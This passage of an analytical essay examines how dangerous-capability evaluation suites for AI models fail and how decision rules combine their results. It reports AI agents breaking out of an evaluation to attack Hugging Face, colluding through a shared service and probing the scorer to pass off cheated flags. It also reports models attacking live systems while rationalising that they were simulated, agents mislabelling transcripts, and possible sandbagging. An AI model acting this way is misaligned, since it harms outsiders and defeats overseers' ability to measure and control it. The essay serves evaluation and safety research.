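Several later claims depend on this one. For example, Anthropic argues that widespread hidden misalignment is very unlikely because it would probably have shown up in earlier models or in assessments. That inference works only if models can't hide the signs. As Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the first were false. In the common-cause model, the chance that the first claim is false is part of b. If that chance were 5% and every other argument depended on the claim, adding more of those arguments could not reduce the risk of joint failure below 5%.

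Mowshowitz thinks that the claim is probably true for now but objects to the evidence, because it comes from evaluations. A model with strong covert abilities might recognize those evaluations too. Anthropic lists closely related limitations:

- Models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
- Relevant abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.
- Models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes.
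- Misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

The first and third limitations bear most directly on a suite of capability tests, since either could make many results misleading at once.

To check for this cause, a team can replace signs of testing in a few tasks, such as artificial file names or instructions that mention an evaluation, with material from real work. People should attempt both versions to confirm that the new one isn't easier. The team can also train the model briefly on correct answers, which revealed the hidden abilities in the auditing game that Taylor and colleagues ran. If scores rise across several subjects, the original results probably understated the model's abilities. If they don't, the model may lack the ability, or it may still recognize the revised tests.

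### Leaked questions

When test questions and answers get into training data, a model's score reflects memorization as well as ability. This usually raises scores in a dangerous-capability suite, so it is more likely to cause false alarms than misses.

Leaks can hide hazards too. A model may recognize a familiar question as part of a test. If a developer uses published questions to train refusals, or removes related material from training data, the score on those questions may fall without the wider ability being removed. Once leaked answers have pushed scores near the maximum, the test can no longer show that the ability is growing.

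OpenAI's troubleshooting tests show no obvious sign that leaks inflated the scores. GPT-6 Astra did better on errors in unpublished procedures than on errors in published ones, the opposite of what one would expect from memorization. The two tests differ in other ways, though, so this is weak evidence.

A better check is to write new questions for several tests and have experts confirm that the new questions are as hard as the old ones. If a model scores 80% on 60 old questions and 60% on 60 new ones, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 4 to 36 percentage points. A similar drop on several tests would be much stronger evidence of a leak than a drop on one.

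New questions also leak eventually. *Proof of Time* reduces the problem by giving models only material from before a cutoff date and scoring them against later outcomes. The unpublished laboratory results in OpenAI's Bio-Probe test offer similar protection.

### Graders that make the same mistakes

Evaluators often use AI models to grade written answers, and using a panel of graders may protect against one model's errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how much protection a panel gives. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct.

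The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. Nine judges therefore count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes under the formula for the effective number of tests. Five judges already count as 1.96, so the other four add only 0.22.

Kohli repeated the experiment on two more sets of sentences and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers:

| Task | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge |
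|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better answer | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

A team couldn't just use the best judge, because identifying it requires already knowing the right answers. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes didn't solve the problem either, and the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

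Kohli's data show how often all the judges fail together, which an effective number doesn't. In the first set, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. A team that sent only disagreements to a human would have accepted all 29 wrong answers.

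In these results, most of the dependence between the judges' errors must come from items that mislead many of the judges but not all of them. If a single cause had made all nine judges wrong on 5.1% of the items and their errors had otherwise been independent, the average correlation would have been only about 0.11.

Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce their shared errors. Errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Changing the wording of the instructions made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike, leaving 1.94 effective votes.

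Kohli tested short classification and preference tasks with models that are now old, and people disagreed about many of the sentences. But even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. Graders of laboratory procedures or cyberattacks could be either more alike or less alike than the graders on this panel. Human graders share errors too, but Kohli estimated that ten people would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three sets of sentences.

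Using one grader for many transcripts creates a similar weakness. *Sandbagging*, an online summary of Anthropic's methods, describes a check for deliberate underperformance in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed 1,000 transcripts. Of these, 403 came from Claude Mythos Preview on tasks outside biology and 597 from a helpful-only version on biology tasks. Reviewing this many transcripts reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't help with any form of underperformance that the grader fails to recognize.

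A grader could also give wrong marks deliberately. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that AI agents in some of its simulations had mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later. These were not real incidents, but they are a reason not to let similar models produce and grade all the evidence.

Evaluators can check for shared grading errors by having experts re-mark a sample without seeing the AI grades. The sample should include unanimous verdicts, especially failures. If 9.1% of unanimous verdicts were wrong, as in Kohli's first set, a random sample of 50 of them would contain at least one error about 99% of the time. If errors repeat across several tests, evaluators should replace the grader or its instructions before adding another test.

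### Different methods and outside evaluators

A team can make a ninth test more useful by listing what the first eight have in common, including the model variant, scaffold, budget, source of questions and grader, and designing the new test to share as few of these as possible. The robot experiments by Liu and colleagues are a good example, because the assembled DNA showed whether the model had succeeded.

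Different methods can also help when a team searches its own records. Anthropic first used an AI agent to look for break-ins in about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic found this set, which contained the fourth incident, only while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Because the second stage relied on Claude's judgment, the search could still have missed incidents that Claude doesn't recognize.

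METR contributed indirectly to this discovery, but outside evaluators have also found gaps themselves. In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4 and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It disagreed on one point, arguing that the model could in theory do significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations would not make obvious. METR considered this unlikely and recommended more tests.

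How much an outsider adds depends on what it can change:

| Outsider's role | What it changes | What it still shares with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews the developer's report | Interpretation | All the measurements |
| Marks the transcripts again | Interpretation and grading | Tasks, tools, budget and model variant |
| Runs its own tests | Tasks, tools, budget and grading | Model variant, including its refusals |
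| Runs its own tests on several variants and can train them | Elicitation as well | Causes that neither team has considered |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had the first of these roles when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. A review based only on the report can find a weak argument but can't reveal that every score in the report is too low.

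METR used more evidence of its own in an earlier review, its March 2026 assessment of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. It drew on its own measurement of the length of task the model could complete and on preliminary results from several unreleased evaluations. SecureBio's protein-design task illustrates why separate measurements matter, since it revealed a change in GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI's capsid test had barely detected.

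These cases show that outsiders can find different things, but not how often they do. The reviews that attract attention may be the ones that found something, and none of them compared an outside test with an equally expensive test inside the company. A fair comparison would give an outside team and a company team the same models, with abilities planted in them, and count what each team finds that the other misses.

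Until somebody does this, a company can choose outside evaluators based on the weaknesses it has already found in its own tests. If scores rose together when the company switched to a different scaffold, it should look for a team that builds its own scaffold. If the model refused throughout the suite, the outside team will need a variant of the model that doesn't refuse, or it will repeat the same failures.

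## Comparing the suite's verdicts with trials and incidents

Software teams judge a test suite partly by the faults it misses. If tests find 45 faults before a release and users report another five afterwards, the suite caught 90% of the known faults. The team then works out why the suite missed each of the five and writes a test that would have caught it.

An AI team can do something similar with controlled trials, in which some people get help from a model and others don't, and with incidents, in which a model does harm or comes close. It compares each result with the verdict the suite had given beforehand:

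| Suite's verdict | Trial or incident reveals the hazard | Trial finds no sign of the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | Agreement | Possible false alarm |
| Below the threshold | Miss | Agreement |
| No test of this hazard | Hazard never tested | Nothing to compare |

When a test misses a hazard it was meant to detect, evaluators usually need to repair that test, for example with stronger elicitation or better scoring, but a hazard that nobody tested needs a new row in the coverage matrix.

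The right-hand column is weaker evidence than the middle one, because a trial can fail to detect a real effect. A long period without incidents is weaker still. If a suite flags a hazard and the company adds safeguards, they may prevent the incident that would have confirmed the warning.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported what was then the largest public trial of this kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked through 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone.

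The trial's three core tasks, growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a gene-therapy virus, modeled how someone would make a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants worked alone with a goal for each task but no procedure, and had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

The models were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Most were from the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and GPT-4 generations, and GPT-5 was available for the last two weeks.

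Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Almost everyone had expected much more success in both groups:

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
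| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Other results were more favorable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps across four of the tasks, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. After seeing the data, they also built a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

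Models of that generation had looked far stronger on written tests. Hong and colleagues chose them for their scores on tests including ProtocolQA and the Virology Capabilities Test, and note that leading models were outperforming experts on tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Companies had acted on such evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that several released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

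### Two readings of the result

The results may mean that written tests overstate the danger. Experts write the questions in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or recognize a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle cells in a way that text can't. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

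The other reading is that the trial was too small to detect the effect and the models are now out of date. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would have only a 36% chance of detecting the effect if AI help doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, and a 73% chance if it tripled them. In evaluation terms, the trial's miss probabilities were 64% and 27%.

Suppose someone thought beforehand that the models were equally likely to have no effect or an effect of a given size, and that the trial had a 5% chance of a false alarm:

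| Effect on the odds of finishing | Chance the effect is real after no significant difference | Chance after a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 40% | 88% |
| Tripled | 22% | 94% |

The null result is therefore weak evidence against a doubling of the completion rate and fairly good evidence against a tripling. Forecasters expected AI help to multiply completion by 2.25, which the result doesn't rule out because the interval extends to 2.62. They also expected 27% of novices with AI to finish, but that forecast was too high, since four successes in 77 put the true rate below about 13%.

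The companies had said only that they could not rule out meaningful help, and the trial doesn't rule it out either. A team should record the result as a possible false alarm for mid-2025 models, and note that the participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory and had only four hours of training in using AI.

Later exercises with stronger models leave the question open. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts averaged 0.221. In a planning exercise, five biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to devise a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without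 the model. But every team had the model, so the exercise can't measure how much it helped, and no team had to carry out its plan in a laboratory.

Anthropic's testers also noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. This fits Hong and colleagues' explanation of why their novices struggled, so when a new model scores higher on written tests than the last one, the improvement may help experts more than beginners.

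### What the trial implies for the next test

More written tests could hardly settle which reading is right. Under both readings the models write good answers, and the difference is whether a novice can turn those answers into laboratory work. If the chance that novices can do so is 50%, a high score on a ninth written test would leave it at about 50%. By the calculation above, a trial like this one would move it to 22% or 94%, depending on its result, if the effect were a tripling of the odds.

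It also costs far more. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of about 22,600 paid hours in the laboratory. A trial would need more than 300 people in each group, at least four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, starting from the internet group's success rate.

A better design can save some of that money. So few people finished that the core outcome revealed little about the other 90%, while the record of intermediate steps provided information about nearly everyone. A new trial could use progress through those steps as its main outcome and choose tasks that a fair share of novices complete. It should use current models and give participants more practice with them. Even then, a team might reserve trials for models clearly more capable than the last one tested. Anthropic may skip trials for models that don't advance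 the frontier, on the grounds that the trials are unlikely to change the assessment.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Incidents can reveal hazards that a team didn't think to test. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for cyber ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

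The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack and retrieve a hidden "flag" as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some found they could leave messages in a shared service for installing software. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

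Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended, because the specified vulnerability didn't allow a working attack. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

OpenAI's report presents the attack as an attempt to find solutions, but METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. They had already found a way to generate the flags, but expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not set up that check, so an agent could have submitted such a flag and been credited with an attack it never carried out.

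A sensible follow-up test would include both an answer key that agents could reach by breaking the rules and a scoring system they could examine or alter. The answer key would help detect attempts to get answers, and the scoring system would help detect attempts to deceive the scorer.

METR's account has limits too. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates in scope and agreed with METR on seven questions. Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found errors in its analysis and couldn't rule out deliberate deception.

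### Which parts had earlier evaluations covered?

The break-in combined several hazards, and the earlier evaluations had covered them unevenly:

| Part of the incident | Earlier testing | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Turning software flaws into attacks | ExploitGym measures this directly | Agreement |
| Attacking a production system from start to finish | OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 could not do this against hardened targets | Unclear |
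| Hundreds of agents pooling their discoveries | ExploitGym scores agents that work separately | Never tested |
| Attacking outsiders when a task has no proper solution | OpenAI built a test of this after the incident | Never tested |

The second row is unclear because METR attributes about 95% of the agents to an internal research model and only about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. One GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face server, but it was reproducing an attack that another agent had developed, and its attempts to get much further failed. The incident shows that a verdict about one agent is a poor guide to what hundreds can do together, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.6 could have done the whole job alone.

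OpenAI never intended to release the research model, so a suite that it ran only before releases would not have covered the model. OpenAI now plans to run alignment evaluations on models that it uses only internally.

There were also warnings that no benchmark score would have recorded. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several and failed to act on them. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On June 27, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop. On July 5, OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator access to the shared service. It rebuilt the service and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7, and the new message board appeared the next day.

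Those near misses were enough to justify a new test before any outsider was harmed. A team could have given agents an impossible task in a test environment with a monitored way to escape, then counted how often they used it.

OpenAI's later test measures how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and instructions that OpenAI gives to customers. A model therefore needs separate entries for research use and public use, since a low rate in one could hide a serious risk in the other.

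### Why Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's incidents led it to change a published verdict. By late June 2026, the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two configurations of one model, rated alignment risk "very low". Alignment risk here means the chance of catastrophic harm from a model acting in ways its developer didn't intend. Anthropic (2026) confirmed the rating when it corrected a summary that had said "low", and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated the rating for Fable 5 on July 24.

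Six days later, the company disclosed three of the four cases in which Claude models had attacked real systems during cyber evaluations. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported another, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the Institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so the misconfiguration in the other cases can't explain this one.

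The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after these disclosures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's August risk report as saying that its arguments "likely still support" the earlier rating. Anthropic had therefore become less confident in its assessment but had not concluded that the models had become more dangerous.

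If a suite gives a reassuring verdict and an incident then reveals worse behavior than the suite had found, it seems reasonable for the team to also doubt the suite's other reassuring verdicts, at least those that depend on the same tests.

Anthropic acknowledges that its tests before release didn't anticipate the incidents. The behavior emerged in a situation that nobody had tested, a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. But earlier system cards had described milder forms of it, including reckless attempts to finish a task and reasoning that explained away inconvenient evidence. The behavior was a miss because the suite detected it but understated how severe it could become.

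Classifications like these can change. In July, Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude repeatedly called the internet simulated in its written reasoning. After editing the transcripts and rerunning the models from different points, Anthropic concluded that this reasoning was biased. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. In the reruns, it carried on even when researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

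### Building a test from an escaped hazard

An incident also gives evaluators a model known to have a real hazard, which they rarely have. A good new test should flag that model. The model can therefore serve the same purpose as one with a planted capability, without the worry that the hazard is artificial.

Anthropic's new test passes this check. It recreates the misconfigured exercise, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. If the runs are independent, a model with a 30% rate has about a 97% chance of taking such an action at least once in ten runs.

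Cyber exercises that have a proper solution show only by accident what a model does when there isn't one, so adding 50 more would improve detection of this hazard very little. The new test costs much less than a laboratory trial, but it needs a secure environment because it is designed to draw the model into attacking something.

In every harmful run of the test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows whether they would do the same on the real internet. A test that matches one incident too closely could also catch only that incident. Anthropic built several versions of the test, including one inspired by the Hugging Face attack and tasks that a model can't finish without breaking out of its test environment.

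### The limits of learning from incidents

There are too few incidents to calculate the share of hazards caught, as a software team would. Siddik (2026) reviews the OpenAI case and Anthropic's first three cases in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* and points out that neither record shows how often such events recur. The four cases happened in different environments and for different technical reasons, so even adding them together is questionable.

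Most of the recent cases also concern what models are inclined to do. An incident can show that a model has an ability, such as breaking into a server, but a model with the same ability that stays within its instructions causes no incident. For hazards that depend on a human attacker, such as help with a biological weapon, an incident requires someone who wants to cause harm, gets past the safeguards and attracts notice. Incidents will therefore correct a suite's verdicts on behavior much sooner than its verdicts on biology, where trials remain the main check.

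Reporting is uneven as well. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it. Anthropic missed its fourth case in its first search. Companies that search harder find more incidents, so a raw count makes careful companies look worse. Public databases also add noise. A monitor hosted by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has an entry titled *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), which treats the publication of a risk report as an incident or hazard.

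A team that keeps its own record can avoid some of these problems by noting for each entry which model was involved, which safeguards were on, what the suite had concluded beforehand and how someone noticed the incident. It should also log its searches, including those that found nothing, because an empty record is some evidence of safety after a search of 481 million transcripts but no evidence if the company never looked.

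## Turning many results into one verdict

A company can reach the wrong verdict about a model even if one of its tests revealed the hazard, because the verdict also depends on how the company combines separate results (its decision rule). The formula for marginal detection assumes that one warning is enough for the company to act. Under other rules, the same extra test can make the company less likely to act on a real hazard.

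### Five tests, then six

Suppose five independent tests each flag a dangerous model with probability 0.6 and a safe one with probability 0.05. If each of k tests flags a model with probability p, the chance that exactly j of them do is:

(number of ways to choose j tests from k) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ

Summing these chances over every j that satisfies a rule gives the rule's detection rate for dangerous models and its false-alarm rate for safe models.

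| Rule | Detection, 5 tests | Detection, 6 tests | False alarms, 5 tests | False alarms, 6 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any test flags | 99.0% | 99.6% | 22.6% | 26.5% |
| At least three flag | 68.3% | 82.1% | 0.12% | 0.22% |
| More than half flag | 68.3% | 54.4% | 0.12% | 0.01% |
| All flag | 7.8% | 4.7% | near 0 | near 0 |

The second and third rules are identical for five tests, since both require three flags. With six tests, "more than half" means four flags, so detection falls by 14 points, whereas it rises by 14 points if three flags are still enough. A seventh test would raise detection under the "more than half" rule to 71%. A team that plans to use a majority rule should therefore decide how many flags to require when it adds tests.

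The any-flag rule detects the most but raises more false alarms as the suite grows. With eight such tests, a safe model has a 34% chance of at least one flag, and a ninth test raises that to 37%. Whether this is acceptable depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. With five tests and one model in ten dangerous, the any-flag rule is better than the three-flag rule if a miss does more than about 6.6 times as much harm as a false alarm.

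A company can also hold the overall false-alarm rate at 5% by making every test stricter about what it flags. If scores follow bell curves with equal spread for safe and dangerous models, eight tests like these would then detect 92.5% of dangerous models. Adding an equally good ninth test raises detection to 93.6%, but adding one that flags safe and dangerous models equally often lowers it to 91.4%, because the other eight have to become stricter to offset its false alarms.

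### When the tests tend to agree

The results change if the tests depend on one another. Suppose each test flags half of the dangerous models with probability 0.9 and the other half, which have a different hazard, with probability 0.3. The average is still 0.6. Suppose also that each test flags one safe model in ten with probability 0.41 and the rest with probability 0.01, so the average is still 0.05.

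| Rule for five tests | Detection, independent | Detection, dependent | False alarms, independent | False alarms, dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any test flags | 99% | 92% | 23% | 14% |
| At least three flag | 68% | 58% | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| All flag | 8% | 30% | near 0 | 0.1% |

Dependence brings the rules' detection rates closer together, because tests that usually agree behave more like a single test. Adding a sixth test still changes detection in the same direction under each rule. If one flag is enough, detection rises from 92% to 94%, a bigger gain than with independent tests, where detection had almost no room to improve. If more than half must flag, it falls from 58% to 53%, a much smaller loss than with independent tests. If all must flag, it falls from 30% to 27%, about the same loss as with independent tests.

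### Rules that hide a warning

A company may instead keep a model below the threshold as long as it has a serious weakness. This is equivalent to the all-must-flag rule, because a model must have none of the weaknesses to reach the threshold. Suppose a model is dangerous, and each check for a weakness has a 90% chance of finding it capable enough. If the checks are independent, the model will pass two of them 81% of the time, four 66% of the time and six 53% of the time. Each new check adds another possible reason to conclude that the model is below the threshold, so the rule becomes more lenient as testing becomes more thorough.

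The rule is still right if each weakness would stop an attacker, but not if attackers could make up for the weakness themselves or with another tool. One way to check is to give human specialists the same exercise. If the best specialists also write over-optimistic plans, over-optimism can't be what keeps a model from replacing them.

Averaging hides warnings in a different way. Suppose a company acts when the average score reaches 40. A model that scores 90 on one test and 30 on four others averages 42. If the model scores 20 on a sixth test, the average drops to 38 and the warning disappears, although the model can still do the tasks that earned it a 90.

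If a hazard raises the score on one of k independent tests by d standard deviations, it raises the average score by only d/k. Noise in the average shrinks by a factor of √k, so the hazard raises the average by d/√k of the average's own standard deviations. A rise of three standard deviations on one test is hard to overlook, but in an average of nine tests it looks like a rise of one. Averaging works well for repeated runs of one test, where the differences between scores are mostly noise, but in a suite that covers several hazards, those differences may be evidence of a hazard.

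### How Anthropic reaches its verdicts

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns significant help to people with basic technical training in making known weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and a model reaches it if it can replace the scarce experts that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2, using this evidence:

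| Evidence | Threshold | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | CB-1 | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Evading DNA screening | CB-1 | Five criteria met for all 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
| Modeling and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | 75th percentile of 57 people | Exceeded |
| Predicting which altered virus shells assemble | CB-2 | A standard protein model | Exceeded |
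| Red teaming, in which people try to get dangerous help | Both | None, but experts rate help from 0 to 4 | Median of 2 from biologists |
| Planning exercise on a crop disease | Both | None | Generalists came close to specialists |

If exceeding any one benchmark were enough, Mythos 5.1 would be over the CB-2 threshold, because it exceeded a benchmark on both automated tests for it. But Anthropic calls automated evaluations "necessary but not sufficient" for the decision. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 had also exceeded the RNA benchmark, so another model exceeding it could hardly change the verdict, and the decision rested mostly on the people who had worked with the model.

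Anthropic listed four weaknesses that it considered disqualifying for CB-2. Two carried over from Mythos 5:

- The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new.
- It had poor strategic judgment, accepting the user's framing and offering plans that were too optimistic.

Red teaming of Mythos 5.1 added two more:

- It sometimes misrepresented the conclusions of papers it cited.
- It gave estimates without hedging and made plans that ignored stated limits on space and staff.

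This reasoning is closest to a rule that requires a model to overcome every weakness. The list of weaknesses doubled to four from one model to the next, and Anthropic did not say which of them a model would have to overcome to change the verdict. Three weeks later, in its card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no improvement on "several of the weaknesses" from Mythos 5.1. Given that wording, Opus 5.5 may or may not have overcome one of them, but under such a rule that wouldn't change the verdict.

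The expert ratings are also few and vary widely. Of three chemists, two found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which is a 3 on the scale, and the third gave it a 0. The average is 2 and the highest rating is 3, so it matters whether one averages the ratings or takes the highest. No expert has yet given a Claude model a 4, the rating for a world-leading expert and the one that best matches the definition of CB-2. It is unclear from Anthropic's account what would follow if one expert did.

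Anthropic uses a different rule for the DNA screening test, where even the "low concern" level requires success with all ten pathogens by at least one method. If a model had an independent 90% chance of success with each pathogen, it would reach that level with a given method 35% of the time. Adding an eleventh pathogen would lower this to 31%. Anthropic plans to retire the test because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work.

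For automated AI research, either of two conditions is enough. The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. This is itself an "all" rule, so a model that could replace nine-tenths of the staff wouldn't meet it. The second is that AI progress accelerates dramatically, which Anthropic judges by looking for a sustained doubling in pace that it can attribute to AI. Anthropic has stopped running its older automated tests for this verdict because models have passed the best human scores on them. It now relies on its staff's experience with the model, an index of general capability and internal measures, many of which it has redacted.

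This rule gives outside testing no fixed role. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 and gave it five tasks related to AI research. Anthropic cited outside testing as consistent with its verdict, but METR had stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold.

Anthropic assesses some models partly by comparison. It introduced its risk assessments of Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 by noting that neither was more capable overall than its strongest models. A strict version of this comparison, which requires the new model to score lower on every test, gets harder to pass as tests are added. If the new model and the old one are equally capable and their scores differ only by chance, the new model would score lower on all of five independent tests about 3% of the time. A looser version, which accepts any "modest" improvement over the last model,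 can be too lenient, because several modest improvements in a row can add up to a large one that no single comparison reveals.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

GPT-6 Astra crossed the line on three of OpenAI's four biology tests for High and none of the four for Critical, and OpenAI rated it High. OpenAI therefore doesn't require a model to cross the line on every test, but the High result fits both a rule that requires only one test and a rule that requires a majority. With no Critical tests crossed, the model would fall short of Critical under any of these rules. These results therefore can't show how OpenAI would rate a model that crossed the line on one Critical test.

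The decision also depends on human judgment. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had an internal Safety Advisory Group make expert recommendations on safeguards. That year, OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic similarly applies CB-1 to Mythos 5.1, while admitting that it is hard to be fully confident either way. Under a precautionary rule like this, the safeguards stay in place if a test can't rule out the hazard.

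In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that both versions of GPT-6.2 met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry, but only Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

It's unclear how some of the newer evidence on GPT-6.2 should count towards a verdict. Turner quotes OpenAI as saying it has no "indicative threshold" yet for Sequitur Research's simulated laboratory. He also describes a pilot in which two experts in pandemic science tried to get information about new biological threats from a version of Astra without safeguards. They concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" creatively. This resembles the first weakness on Anthropic's list, but two experts using open-ended prompts can't show how often the model would succeed for a more persistent user.

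Outside results on the same model show how much the rule matters. SecureBio compared GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra on six biology measures:

| Measure | Change from GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Up about 3 points |
| Updated virology test | Up about 3 points |
| Human pathogens | Up modestly |
| Molecular biology | Down |
| Highly specialized biology | Down |
| Evading DNA screening | Down 3 points |

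The new model would count as more dangerous if any higher score were enough, but not if most scores had to rise. SecureBio judged the pattern as a whole and described the changes as mixed rather than a distinct step change, which seems fair for differences this small.

Readers know less about how Google DeepMind decides. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, complained that Google's overview for the older Gemini 3 Pro described tests but withheld many of the results, and that Anthropic sometimes did this too. Without the results, an outsider can't tell which rule a company followed, or whether it followed one.

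The published reasoning suggests this classification, although the companies don't use these labels:

| Verdict | Nearest rule | Where judgment comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Model must overcome every disqualifying weakness | Which weaknesses disqualify it |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Precaution when the evidence is unclear | How much doubt is enough |
| Anthropic, AI research | Either of two conditions | Whether AI caused an acceleration |
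| Anthropic, less capable models | Comparison with a stronger model | Whether the comparison covers specialized abilities |
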